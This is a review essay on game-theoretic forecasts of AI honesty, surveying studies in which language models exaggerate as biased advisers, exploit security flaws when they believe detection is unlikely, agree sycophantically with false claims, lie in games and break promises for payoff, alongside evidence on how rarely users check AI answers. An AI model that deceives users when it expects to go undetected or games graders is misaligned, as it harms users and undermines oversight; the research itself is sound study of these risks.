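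*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) asked 24 models to compare 16 values, including truthfulness and privacy, and allowed "equal preference" and "depends" as answers. Depending on the model, 48% to 100% of the answers were one of these two. Forcing a choice therefore produces many rankings that the model wouldn't otherwise give. "Depends" can be a sensible answer, because the importance of telling the truth may vary with the stakes. But a modeller who gets that answer needs a separate payoff table for each kind of case.

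The task around a question can matter more than its wording. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models choose between pairs drawn from 50 outcomes, either with no context or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. Each model made 122,500 choices. The overall order of the outcomes hardly changed between contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96, but 61% of outcomes changed rank between at least two contexts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one human death in six of seven world regions when writing the school essay, but in none when given no context.

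The sizes of the utilities varied more across contexts than their order did. Trhlik and colleagues set the utility of "no change" at zero and calculated how many times as much one outcome was worth as another. For the median pair, this ratio was 2.47 times as large in one context as in another. In the small game, the assigned payoffs make undetected deception worth twice as much as honesty. If a change of context divided that ratio by 2.47, with zero again meaning no change, undetected deception would be worth only 0.81 times as much as honesty, and the AI would never deceive. None of the 50 outcomes was about honesty, so the real variation could be smaller or larger.

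Rewording had much less effect in the same study. In a separate experiment on how models rank countries, changing the context made a significant difference in 37% of tests on Llama 3.3 70B, while paraphrasing did so in 10%. These results fit the stability Mazeika and colleagues found, and suggest that their checks left out the kind of change that matters most. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that the context may change what the model thinks the user expects rather than what it prefers. The distinction may not matter for forecasting behaviour, because either would change the answers.

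A model's choices also depend on whom it is choosing for. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the larger models gave similar rankings of films when asked for their preferences in different words, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.88. The correlation fell to about 0.3 when they were asked what to recommend to a general audience. An assistant often has to choose for other people, so its own preferences may be a poor guide to what it tells users.

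Risky choices may be even less stable. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) compared the advice that models gave when a prompt described the same odds as gains or as losses. The advice differed in 34% of comparisons, against 7% when the researchers repeated the same prompt. If models' own choices between gambles shift this much, nobody can derive a single payoff scale from them.

### Whether preferences predict actions

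Mahajan and colleagues compared how models ranked values in the abstract with the rankings implied by their choices in 3,000 described dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation between the two rankings was about 0.2 when the model had to choose every time. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could answer "equal preference" or "depends" in the abstract comparisons, because weak preferences dropped out. When models could also decline to choose in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, because few definite choices remained. A researcher could therefore report that the same model does or doesn't act on its values, depending on which answers the test allows.

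In the dilemmas, models still only state what they would do. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models do better work for outcomes they prefer. They first fitted utilities for seven models using the method from *Utility Engineering*, and the utilities predicted 94% of held-out choices. Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, translations and reports on technical failures for a supposed competition. Zhou and Ackerman told it that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, such as saving people in a named country from a terminal illness. A panel of language models compared pairs of entries without seeing the promised outcomes.

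| Difference between the two prompts | How often the first entry won |
|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranks high, against one it ranks low | 51.2% |
| Instruction to make a strong effort, against none | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer, against "a skilled" one | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome, against no outcome | 40.5% |

Preferred outcomes made no reliable difference to the quality of any model's work on any task. Raising the stakes didn't help, and even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives produced no better work than a prompt that mentioned no outcome. The models could evidently do better, because a direct instruction improved their work in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task.

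Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices aren't evidence that the preferences behind them motivate a model elsewhere. One objection is that the models may not have believed in the sponsor. They did worse work for harmful causes, which suggests that they didn't simply ignore the promised outcomes, but training against helping with harmful requests could explain that even if they didn't believe in the sponsor. The latest frontier models were also too expensive for Zhou and Ackerman to test.

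Preferences may predict some kinds of behaviour better than others. According to Zhou and Ackerman, Slama and colleagues (2026) found that models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusal patterns, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. Deceiving a user is a choice about what to say, so it is more like giving advice than writing a better essay. The task performance results are therefore weaker evidence against honesty payoffs than they first appear, and the correlation in Ren and colleagues' appendix is evidence in favour of them. Fitted utilities deserve some weight in predicting which of two models lies more, but very little in predicting how often either one lies.

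### Payoffs as training targets

Developers can also build payoffs into training. Zhu and colleagues did this with a small language model, scoring each answer once for the user and once for the AI with weights they fixed beforehand. The user's score was based 50% on the answer's quality, 20% on its length, and 30% on how long the user had to wait for the reasoning. The AI's score was based 40% on quality, 20% on length, and 40% on whether the reasoning followed a set format that included a sound payoff table. The training reward was the square root of the product of the two scores, so an answer that scored zero for either the user or the AI earned no reward.

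These weights specify what the developer wants to build, so they can't be false in the way an estimate of an existing AI's preferences can. They can still be a bad specification, and the finished model can still fail to meet it. As Turner argues, training on a score doesn't guarantee that the model will pursue what the score was meant to measure.

Zhu and colleagues tested the trained model on three sets of questions unlike those in training. Its combined score was 10.5% higher on average than that of the best alternative. However, the same language model judged the answers in training and in testing, so an assistant that had only learned to produce answers the judge scores highly would also have done well. As a more independent check, three people rated answers to 20 questions from each of four test sets. They gave the trained model an average of 4.15 out of 5, against 3.73 for a version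 trained only on examples. These ratings are encouraging, but the study was small, and people can be satisfied with an answer that deceives them.

The choice of weights also needs a defence. Zhu and colleagues trained one version on the user's score alone, and it gave users higher scores on three of the four main test sets. Giving the AI its own score therefore lowered users' scores on those sets, even though the AI's score mostly reflects what the developers wanted from the model. The researchers varied the weights slightly and concluded that the results were stable. But they list some sets of weights twice, with results up to 2.9 percentage points apart, and most of the differences between weights are no larger than that.

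Honesty is harder to specify than length or format, because a grader can reward only what looks honest. Suppose a developer's graders give 2 to an honest answer, −2 to a deception they catch, and 4 to a deception they miss, because it reads like an unusually good answer. If they catch a share *g* of deceptions, deceiving scores 4(1 − *g*) − 2*g* on average, which is more than honesty scores whenever *g* is below one third. Even if the developer meant to make honesty the best choice, careless grading would reproduce the payoffs of the small game. Anyone relying on the specification would have to measure how much deception the graders miss.

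The payoffs can also change after training. Zhu and colleagues' model writes out a payoff table before it answers, and a provider can interrupt it, edit the table and let it continue. In their example, adding a penalty for each token to the user's payoffs changed the response from a clarifying question to a direct answer. This suggests that the written payoffs guide the model's response. The tables aren't a record of preferences it already had, though. During training it sometimes gave both players identical payoffs, so the researchers rewarded it for making them differ. They acknowledge that a provider could edit the table to favour its own profits over users' interests, and argue that an explicit table at least makes such edits possible to audit. An audit protects users only if someone outside the provider can see the edited table.

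## Whether language models play as predicted once the payoffs are stated

An experimenter can write payoffs into an AI system's prompt instead of measuring its preferences. If the model then plays the equilibrium, the result supports the claim that AI systems behave as the theory predicts if they have those payoffs. If the model doesn't play the equilibrium, a forecast could fail even if the modeller had every payoff right.

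However, stated payoffs may not replace the values a model already has. A model whose prompt makes a successful lie worth 100 points may still be averse to lying, or indifferent to points. When its play differs from the prediction, the model may have failed to find the equilibrium, or it may be acting on payoffs other than those in the prompt.

### An adviser that wants a higher estimate

In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published a game about an adviser who knows something the user doesn't. Suppose a product's quality is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The adviser knows the number and sends the user a message, and the user then chooses an estimate. The user wants the estimate to match the true quality, while the adviser wants it to be higher by an amount *b*, called the bias. Each player's payoff falls by the square of the distance between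 the estimate and the one they want. Sending a message doesn't itself change either payoff, and the user can't check whether the message is true.

Exact reports can't be an equilibrium. Suppose *b* is 0.12 and the user believes every number. An adviser who knows that the quality is 0.5 will report 0.62. A user who expects this will subtract 0.12, so the adviser will report 0.74 instead, and so on.

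Vaguer messages can be an equilibrium. Suppose the adviser says only "low" or "high", with the boundary at 0.26. A user who hears "low" estimates 0.13 and one who hears "high" estimates 0.63, the midpoints of their intervals. If the quality is 0.26, the adviser's ideal estimate is 0.38, halfway between the two, so it has no preference between the messages. It prefers "low" for any quality below the boundary and "high" for any above it, so it has no reason to misreport.

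The higher intervals have to be wider, because the adviser is always tempted to send a higher message. Each interval is longer than the one below it by 4*b*. If there are *N* intervals, the lowest has length

(1 − 2*bN*(*N* − 1)) / *N*

which must be greater than zero. When *b* is 0.12, two intervals have lengths of 0.26 and 0.74, and three are impossible because the formula gives a negative length. When *b* is 0.01, the adviser can use up to seven. Equilibria with fewer intervals also exist, including one in which the message reveals nothing, so the theory sets a maximum for how much the adviser reveals instead of predicting a single amount.

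*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Amiri-Margavi and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama 3.3 70B in the adviser's role. Each prompt gave the true value, the bias and the adviser's own goal, and asked for one short message. Combining five levels of bias, three versions of the prompt and 200 true values gave 12,000 calls across the four models. No user took part. The researchers estimated statistically what a reader familiar with a model's messages could infer from each one. They scored informativeness from 0, if the messages revealed nothing, to 1, if they revealed which of 20 equal bands the true value was in.

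| Bias (*b*) | Most intervals possible | Highest informativeness in equilibrium | Observed informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.94 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.89 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.83 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.78 |

As the theory predicted, the models revealed less information as the bias grew. But the amount they revealed fell by only 18% between the smallest bias and the largest, while the predicted maximum falls by 65%. At every positive bias, their messages revealed far more than any equilibrium allows. People also reveal more than the theory predicts in laboratory versions of this game, so the failure isn't unique to language models.

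The models usually stated a number close to the truth plus *b* instead of naming an interval. When *b* was 0.04, for example, they reported about 0.53 on average for a true value of 0.5. A user who acts on the number as given ends up with almost exactly the estimate the adviser wants, so adding *b* is the adviser's best response to a user who always complies. It is also deceptive in the sense used for the small game, because the model reports a number higher than its information supports. Hasani Balyani and colleagues are therefore too generous to the models when they call this over-revelation and conclude that the incentive to mislead "is, for now, not being exploited". The models may have responded to their payoffs quite well, but as if the user were more trusting than the equilibrium assumes.

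One prompt told the model to maximise its own payoff, and another said that accurate and honest communication was important. Informativeness differed by less than 0.04 between them. But a constant exaggeration doesn't affect this measure, because a reader who knows that a model always adds 0.12 can subtract it, so the comparison doesn't show whether the request for honesty made the reports more truthful. The request probably didn't remove the exaggeration, since the average exaggeration across all the prompts was almost exactly *b*.

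The result also depended on how the researchers read the messages, about 98% of which contained a number. When they instead used a tool that compares the meaning of sentences but can't read numerical values, average measured informativeness fell to 0.30, close to the average of 0.32 for the most informative equilibria. An analyst who had used only that tool might have concluded that the theory was correct. The researchers rejected the tool because it also failed to recover the truth when the bias was zero, where the models reported the true value almost perfectly.

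To test whether the models understood the game, the researchers asked each one 15 times for the user's and the adviser's ideal estimates. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered correctly every time, GPT-4o 13 times, Gemini 10 times and Llama once. The overall success rate was 65%, well below the researchers' minimum of 90%. Excluding Llama hardly changed the main result, but its messages are weak evidence of how it responds to incentives. The results for Claude and GPT-4o are better evidence that a model can understand the payoffs and still not play the equilibrium.

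### Payoffs and beliefs from the same prompt

The choice that maximises a model's average payoff depends on its beliefs as well as on the payoffs. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) uses a theory by the economists Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo about players who may have no available belief that fits the facts. Such a player picks the best action given its beliefs, observes the results, and adopts the available belief that fits them best. An action can persist if its results lead to a belief that justifies it, even if that belief is wrong.

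In their model of deception, an AI gets 100 for deceiving successfully, 10 for honesty, and −100 if someone catches it deceiving. If the chance of getting caught is *p*, deception is worth 100(1 − *p*) − 100*p* on average, or 100 − 200*p*. This equals 10 when *p* is 0.45, so deception pays below that risk and honesty pays above it. With *S* for the payoff from success, *H* for honesty and *F* for failure, the threshold is

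(*S* − *H*) / (*S* − *F*)

The threshold depends on the payoffs. It rises to 90/120, or 0.75, if the penalty for failure is 20 instead of 100, and falls to 0.25 if honesty is worth 50 instead of 10. With the payoffs of the small game, the formula gives a threshold of one third, which is the chance of getting caught when the user complies two thirds of the time.

Xu and colleagues argue that the AI's behaviour depends on whether it can believe that the risk is above or below the threshold of 0.45. If it can only believe that the risk is lower, it will go on deceiving however often it gets caught. If it can only believe that the risk is higher, it will stay honest even if nobody is watching. If it can believe either, honesty can last, but an AI that has stopped deceiving no longer learns what the risk is and might become optimistic again.

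They tested this on Qwen2.5-72B, Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 Nano. In each of 50 rounds, the model chose whether to exploit a security flaw or report it, after seeing what had happened in the previous ten. The actual chance of detection ranged from 0 to 100%. Each model played as three characters with different beliefs:

| Character | Risk of getting caught, according to the prompt | Behaviour |
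|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | below 10% | exploited the flaw almost every time, even when detection was nearly certain |
| Conflicted | past frequency, kept between 10% and 60% | exploited it less often as the real risk rose, but often didn't stop above 45% |
| Pessimistic | above 90% | almost never exploited it, even when there was no risk |

Xu and colleagues conclude that an AI's beliefs, not the real risk, determine whether it is safe, but their prompts nearly dictated the behaviour. The overconfident character's prompt included the line "you rarely update this belief, even after failures", and the model kept losing 100 points a round when it could have earned 10. The pessimistic character was also told that safety was its highest priority, so the prompt set its values as well as its beliefs. The experiment shows that models will act on stated beliefs despite contrary evidence, but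 not what a deployed assistant believes about its own chance of getting caught or whether evidence would change that belief.

Small-sample error may be enough to explain the conflicted character's behaviour. With only ten past rounds, a model can easily misjudge the risk. If the real risk is 50%, a model that exploits the flaw ten times will be caught four times or fewer 38% of the time, and will then estimate a risk below 45%. We would expect a player who estimates frequencies from so few rounds to mix deception and honesty near the threshold.

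The experiment also kept the payoffs fixed, so it barely tested the threshold. A belief below 10% or above 90% gives the same prediction for any threshold between those values. Cutting the penalty for failure to 20 would be a sharper test. The threshold would rise to 75%, above any belief the conflicted character can hold, so the theory predicts that it would deceive every time, even when detection is certain. If the character still became honest, the theory would have failed a test in which the prompt didn't specify the answer.

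### A simpler rule for the sycophancy results

The other experiment in *Epistemic Traps* is about sycophancy, and its prompt didn't include instructions on what the models should believe. A user states something false, such as that the earth is flat, and the AI can agree or correct them. Each action has its own probability of earning a reward, and an AI that knew both probabilities would choose the action with the higher one.

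Xu and colleagues assume that the AI can't separately estimate how often agreement and correction are rewarded. If it estimates that agreement is rewarded with probability θ (theta), it treats the probability for correction as 1 − θ. Suppose agreement is rewarded 60% of the time and correction 90%. An AI that always agrees will learn that θ is 0.6, infer that correction would be rewarded only 40% of the time, and continue to agree. If both actions are rewarded less than half the time, trying either one makes the other look better, so the AI alternates between them.

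Because the AI is assumed to believe that the probabilities of correction and agreement succeeding add up to 1, the boundaries between the kinds of behaviour are at 0.5. The AI is certain to settle on correction only if correction succeeds more than half the time and agreement less than half. If the AI instead believed that the probabilities add up to 1.4, the boundaries would be at 0.7. So although the experimenters chose the rewards, the predictions also depend on a belief the researchers assigned by judgement.

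The same six models played 50 rounds at each point on a ten-by-ten grid of reward probabilities, again with a record of the last ten rounds. The prompt told them to maximise a user satisfaction score and to look at the record to see what earned rewards. The models rarely agreed with the false claim when only correction succeeded more than half the time, and almost always agreed when only agreement did. Their behaviour varied widely between runs when both actions usually succeeded, and they switched between actions most often when both usually failed. All four results match the theory.

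A much simpler rule produces similar patterns. Suppose the model repeats its last action if it earned a reward and switches if it didn't. Let *s* be the chance of a reward for agreeing and *c* the chance for correcting. In the long run, the model must switch from agreeing to correcting as often as it switches back, so if *x* is the share of rounds in which it agrees, *x*(1 − *s*) = (1 − *x*)(1 − *c*). This gives

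*x* = (1 − *c*) / ((1 − *s*) + (1 − *c*))

| Reward for agreeing | Reward for correcting | Belief model | Simple rule: agrees | Simple rule: switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | always corrects | 10% | 18% |
| 90% | 10% | always agrees | 90% | 18% |
| 90% | 90% | settles on either | 50% | 10% |
| 10% | 10% | alternates | 50% | 90% |

The rule reproduces the frequent switching when both actions usually fail. It also produces apparent lock-in when both usually succeed. Xu and colleagues measured behaviour over the last ten rounds. A model that switches 10% of the time would repeat one action throughout those rounds in about 39% of runs, and that action would be equally likely to be agreement or correction.

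The rule doesn't match the experiment perfectly. If agreement succeeds 40% of the time and correction 60%, the rule predicts that the language model will agree in 40% of rounds, but the models in the experiment rarely agreed in that part of the grid. A longer memory removes this mismatch. If the language model keeps an action as long as it has succeeded in more than half of recent rounds, and otherwise switches, it will abandon agreement, try correction and stay with it. If both actions succeed more than half the time, it stays with whichever it tried first, and if neither does, it keeps switching. This revised rule gives the same predictions as the belief model, including the boundaries at 0.5, without assuming that the language model has any belief about the action it isn't taking.

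The two explanations imply the same actions, so an experiment that records only actions can't separate them. A researcher could also ask the models how often they expect the other action to succeed. After many rounds in which agreement has succeeded 90% of the time, a model with the assumed belief should answer that correction would succeed only 10% of the time, while a model following the simple rule could give any answer.

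Xu and colleagues also say that their results definitively rule out standard equilibrium models. However, the standard prediction they use for comparison assumes an AI that is given both probabilities, and the models in the experiment had to learn them. A model that has agreed for ten rounds in a row has no record of what correction earns. It could keep agreeing for that reason alone, even if it could represent the two probabilities separately.

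### Where payoffs matter and where wording matters more

Models follow stated payoffs most closely when the prompt contains little else. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast, on 1,535 stories about risks from AI. Each story has the structure of a standard game. In one, a prisoner's dilemma, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment. The researchers also gave the models 490 prisoner's dilemmas as payoffs with no story, and the models chose the equilibrium action 91% of the time on average.

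When stories described the games without numerical payoffs, copies of the same model reached mutual cooperation in 47% of prisoner's dilemmas on average, ranging from 2% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 98% for Claude Opus 4.5. Adding the numerical payoffs to the stories raised equilibrium play by an average of 7.7 percentage points across the prisoner's dilemmas and games of chicken. The stories already gave the same ranking of outcomes as the numbers, so the models responded more to the change in presentation than to new information about the game.

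A model that cooperates in these stories might be playing an equilibrium of a different game. If it cares about the people an arms race would endanger, its payoff for cooperating may be higher than the minister's. The theory could then still hold, but a modeller who relied on the stated payoffs would have predicted the wrong action. A difference in payoffs can't explain the effect of reordering the options. In games where both players only had to pick the same option, shuffling the list lowered the success rate by 10.5 points, although the payoffs stayed the same.

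*Do Large Language Models Exhibit Spontaneous Rational Deception?* (Taylor and Bergen, 2025) compares how payoffs and wording affect lying. A model chose between two actions and sent its opponent a message in its own words before the opponent chose. The researchers counted a message as deceptive if it named the action the model hadn't taken. They ran each condition 144 times on GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, three Claude models, Mixtral 8x7B, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B.

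| Condition | Deceptive messages, all eight models |
|---|---|
| Matching pennies, where the players' interests conflict | 217 of 1,152 (19%) |
| Stag hunt, where both gain by cooperating | 172 (15%) |
| All payoffs zero | 64 (6%) |
| Matching pennies, but the opponent has already chosen | 50 (4%) |
| Matching pennies, with a reminder that lying is morally wrong | 108 (9%) |

Although nobody had told the models to lie, they lied much more when lying could help them than when it couldn't affect the result, which supports a comparative prediction. But most of the rates were far from equilibrium. In matching pennies, an honest message lets the opponent win every time, so in equilibrium the message has to be uninformative, and if it names an action, it should be false half the time. Llama 3 70B came very close, with 71 deceptions in 144 attempts, while GPT-3.5 Turbo never deceived.

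The reminder that lying is wrong halved deception without changing any payoffs. Its effect varied widely between models, with GPT-4 Turbo dropping from 23 deceptions to none and Llama 3 70B from 71 to 58. A modeller who knew the exact payoffs but not the rest of the prompt could therefore mispredict the amount of deception by a factor of two or more.

In Shi, Zhang and colleagues' *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), models often broke promises to increase their own payoffs. The prompt told a model that it had publicly announced an action, described what the other players had announced, and asked what it would actually do. The nine models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2, Llama 3.3 70B and two versions of Qwen3. On average they broke 56.6% of their promises, from 29% for the smaller Qwen3 model to 68% for Gemini 3 Flash.

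Models broke promises 72.9% of the time when they could gain by doing so without harming the group, but 38.4% of the time when the gain came at the group's expense. They may have given some weight to the other players, even though they were prompted to maximise their own payout. Difficulty could also explain part of the gap, since many of the harmless opportunities came in yes-or-no games, and models made more mistakes when they had to choose a number. They also broke promises in ways that hurt both themselves and the group in 19.3% of the cases where that was possible, which a payoff-maximiser would not do knowingly.

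These rates are weak evidence about lying to users. The experimenters chose the announcements, so the models were breaking promises that had been assigned to them. A model that disregards a sentence about its past announcement may be focusing on the instruction to maximise its payout. Shi and colleagues found that when most of the models broke a promise, they usually didn't acknowledge it in their reasoning.

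Models can also depart from their stated payoffs when the best choice is easy to work out. In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and Mistral Large play a user, a developer and a regulator. In one version, the user gets 4 for trusting a safe AI system, 0.8 for trusting an unsafe one and 0 for refusing, so trusting is better whatever the others do. But when regulation was expensive, GPT-4o tended to refuse as the user. Buscemi and colleagues suggest that the model may have mixed the payoffs with what it learned in training about people's distrust of AI.

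The two models also responded differently when users could make their trust depend on the regulator's reputation. GPT-4o's players moved towards trust, safe development and strict regulation, while Mistral's users still showed little trust. The payoff table was the same for both models, so it can't explain the difference.

All of these models predate the strongest current ones, and it isn't clear which way newer models would differ. Better reasoning should make it easier to work out an equilibrium. In Taylor and Bergen's study, models with higher mathematics scores showed a larger increase in deception when the game changed from stag hunt to matching pennies, but the relationship was not significant in the other two comparisons. Cobben and colleagues found no consistent connection between a model's general ability and how often it reached the best outcome for the group. Later models may be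 better at calculating the best move under the stated payoffs, but also more strongly trained to do something else.

### How a deployed model might reach equilibrium

A forecast based on an equilibrium needs some process that would lead a deployed model to that equilibrium. In the small game, it isn't enough for the model to work out the equilibrium from the payoffs. If the user complies two thirds of the time, honesty and deception are worth the same to the AI, so it has no reason to deceive in exactly 25% of answers instead of in none or all of them. Something has to push the deception rate back when it drifts, such as users checking more after they discover deceptions.

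That kind of adjustment doesn't always settle. Suppose each period the developer releases the version that does best against what users did in the last period, and users do what would have been best against the last version. If they start with honesty and compliance, they cycle through the small game's pairs of choices, spending one period at each. The AI therefore deceives half the time, twice the equilibrium rate of 25%. If both sides adjusted more gradually, the average could be closer to the equilibrium rate.

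Players can also miss an equilibrium because each responds sensibly to a wrong prediction. Cobben and colleagues added messages and contracts to games of chicken. When models read in the prompt that the other side would swerve, they often went straight, which is the best response if the other side does swerve. But the other side was a copy of the same model with similar information, and collisions rose from 6% to 26% with messages and 38% with contracts.

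The best theoretical case that reasoning models will reach equilibrium assumes that they play each other many times. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, builds on a 1993 proof by Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer. They showed that players who update their beliefs about each other by the rules of probability and always choose the best response eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. Language models don't reliably choose the best response, so Kang uses a weaker assumption. The model guesses its opponent's strategy at random, picking more likely strategies more often, and responds as well as possible to that guess.

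This random choice matters less as evidence accumulates. Kang proves that the model's expected loss, on a payoff scale from 0 to 1, is no greater than the chance that two such guesses would differ. That chance is 18% if the model gives one strategy a probability of 90% and another 10%, and about 2% if the probabilities are 99% and 1%. So once the model has nearly identified its opponent's strategy, it plays almost as well as it can.

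The proof needs several conditions. The model must choose from a finite list of possible strategies that includes the opponent's real one, and the opponent's behaviour must eventually rule out every alternative that would call for a different response. Each player must also see what the other did in every round. Kang also excludes some games, describing them intuitively as those without an equilibrium in definite choices, such as rock-paper-scissors. The formal condition allows the small game, although this description seems to exclude it. It is enough that one player could openly commit to an action and, after the others' best response, get at least the lowest payoff the others could hold that player to. A user who commits to checking gets 3, because the AI's best response is honesty. The lowest payoff the AI can hold the user to is −1, so the small game meets the condition.

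Even if a real assistant and user met these conditions, the theorem wouldn't imply a 25% deception rate. A repeated game usually has many equilibria, and Kang proves only that play approaches one of them. In the repeated small game, for example, the AI could deceive in every tenth answer while the user always complies, which gives the AI an average payoff of 2.2 and the user 3.2. If either departed from this pattern, both would return to the original mixed equilibrium, which is worth 2 to each, so neither would want to depart if they cared enough about the future. Any deception rate above zero and below 25% could last in the same way.

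Kang also shows that language models looking only one round ahead can approach an equilibrium of the single-round game. This setting is closer to what most game-theoretic models of AI honesty assume, but each player must still learn to predict the other's next move.

Kang tested the theory by having Qwen 3.5-27B play copies of itself in five repeated games, and the results matched the predictions. However, the agent picked its opponent's likely strategy from a prepared list, and the surrounding program simulated several possible responses and selected the best. The experiment shows that a system designed this way can reach equilibrium, but an ordinary chatbot has no such program to compare its options.

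An assistant's situation also differs from the one in the theorem. It may answer a user only a few times, and it usually can't see whether the user checked an answer. A user who acts on a deceptive answer may find out months later or never. The company can observe much more, by collecting complaints and comparing usage across millions of conversations, and it can retrain the model in response. If behaviour adjusts this way, the company is the player approaching an equilibrium, and the forecast should use the company's payoffs instead of the ones stated in a prompt.

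## What is known about what users gain and lose by complying

To turn the small game's deception rate into a forecast, a modeller needs to estimate how much effort it takes real users to check an answer and how much harm they avoid by checking a deceptive one. Researchers have recorded how often people check AI answers, but those records alone aren't enough to estimate either quantity, because someone who doesn't check may simply trust the AI.

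### Values, beliefs and behaviour

Suppose two users act on an assistant's answers without checking them. For both, checking a deceptive answer would prevent a harm of 4. The first user is trusting. They think 10% of answers are deceptive, so they expect a check to prevent 0.4 of harm on average, which is less than their burden of checking, 1. The second user is busy. They think half of all answers are deceptive, so they expect a check to prevent 2 of harm on average, but their burden of checking is 3.

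| | Trusting user | Busy user |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of checking | 1 | 3 |
| Believed rate of deception | 10% | 50% |
| Choice | complies | complies |
| Choice after learning that the rate is 40% | checks | complies |
| Choice if checking costs half as much | complies | checks |

Both users always comply, but they would respond to different remedies, and their payoffs lead to different forecasts. The game would predict 25% deception if every user had the trusting user's payoffs and 75% if every user had the busy user's.

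Assuming that the players are in equilibrium doesn't help estimate the user's payoffs from the compliance rate, because that rate then depends only on the AI's payoffs. The deception rate would give the ratio of the user's two payoffs, but a forecaster who could already observe that rate wouldn't need the game to predict it.

Researchers can make progress by measuring users' beliefs separately from their payoffs. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), a study of lie detection with AI advice, asked participants how accurate they thought the AI was. Their answers were similar whether or not they were paid for good estimates, and whether they answered before or after seeing the AI's guesses. Participants relied on the AI less when they learned that it was less accurate than they had expected, although their payoffs hadn't changed. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), people judged from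 photographs whether someone was over 21. Those who thought the AI was 10 percentage points more accurate gave its advice about 3 points more weight.

A researcher could also tell people the error rate and see what they would pay for the chance to check an answer. Suppose a user would pay up to 30 pence when 20% of answers are wrong and up to 80 pence when 40% are. Raising the error rate by 20 percentage points makes a check worth 50 pence more, so this user values avoiding a wrong answer at £2.50. At the lower error rate, a check prevents 50 pence of harm on average, but the user would pay only 30 pence, so the effort of checking must account for the other 20. None of the experiments described below varied the error rate and the price of a check in this way.

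### How often people check

The best evidence from ordinary use comes from browsing logs. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, tracked the web pages that 900 US adults visited in March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI Overview, a summary at the top of the results page. People clicked a source cited in the summary on about 1% of visits to these pages. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of visits, compared with 15% when there was no summary.

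People can check a summary without clicking, by comparing it with the other results or searching again, and someone who does click may only want to read more. Chapekis and colleagues also collected the summaries in April, so some may differ from the ones people saw in March. Even so, very few people can have been verifying summaries by reading the cited sources. The logs don't record why, and someone who looks up an actor's age may not doubt the answer or care much if it is wrong.

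In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), chatbot users opened sources more often, though still in a minority of cases. ChatGPT users hovered over about 22% of references and clicked on about 12%, the highest rates of any chatbot in the study. Changing how citations are displayed may not help much. *Seeing to Think?* (2026) compared several citation designs and found that people opened the full text of a source less than once per round with every design.

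People checked far more often in an experiment reported in *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026). The 199 participants answered six hard factual questions with a chatbot that was wrong on half of them, and earned 10 pence for each correct answer. A button next to the chatbot opened a Google search, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. A non-AI source was opened on every question by 82 participants, on only some questions by 54, and never by 63, so the overall rate was somewhere between 46% and 64%. Given the 1% in the browsing logs, a checking rate from one setting is a poor guide to the rate in another.

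Participants opened outside sources about as often for correct answers as for wrong ones. Those who trusted chatbots more checked much less, and people checked more when they thought a question would be hard for the chatbot. Both results suggest that beliefs explain much of the difference between people who check and people who don't. However, Yazan and colleagues measured trust after the task, so what participants found when they checked may have changed it. Reported trust is an imperfect guide to behaviour. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites earlier research in which people's reliance on AI changed from task to task while the trust they reported didn't. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) treats scepticism, verification and reliance as separate outcomes, because a person can doubt an answer and still use it.

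If some people always check and the rest never do, their average rate of checking could be the same as that of a single user who checks at random. But an AI that could tell the two groups apart would have no reason to deceive people who always check or to be honest with people who never do. With the small game's AI payoffs, its rate of deception would then depend on how many users never check, rather than on the average cost of checking.

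Checks in the small game always catch deception, but real checks often miss errors. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, people who opened more non-AI pages were no more accurate, although those who consulted other AI tools were. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent felt confident while missing hidden defects, because they ran generic checks. If a check in the small game caught only half of deceptive answers, it would prevent an average of 2 units of harm instead of 4, and the predicted rate of deception would double to 50%. A modeller therefore has to measure both how well checks work and how much effort they take.

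### Higher stakes and noticed mistakes

People who work with AI agents describe adjusting their checks to the situation. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a qualitative study, participants readily accepted low-stakes output and checked less when they were short of time or the AI had succeeded repeatedly. One participant started checking again after the AI cited an article that didn't exist, which they said "snapped me out of it". The harm from an error, the burden of checking and the user's beliefs about the AI can therefore all change within a day. Users may also be slow to correct their beliefs, because someone who has stopped checking will miss most of the errors that would change their mind.

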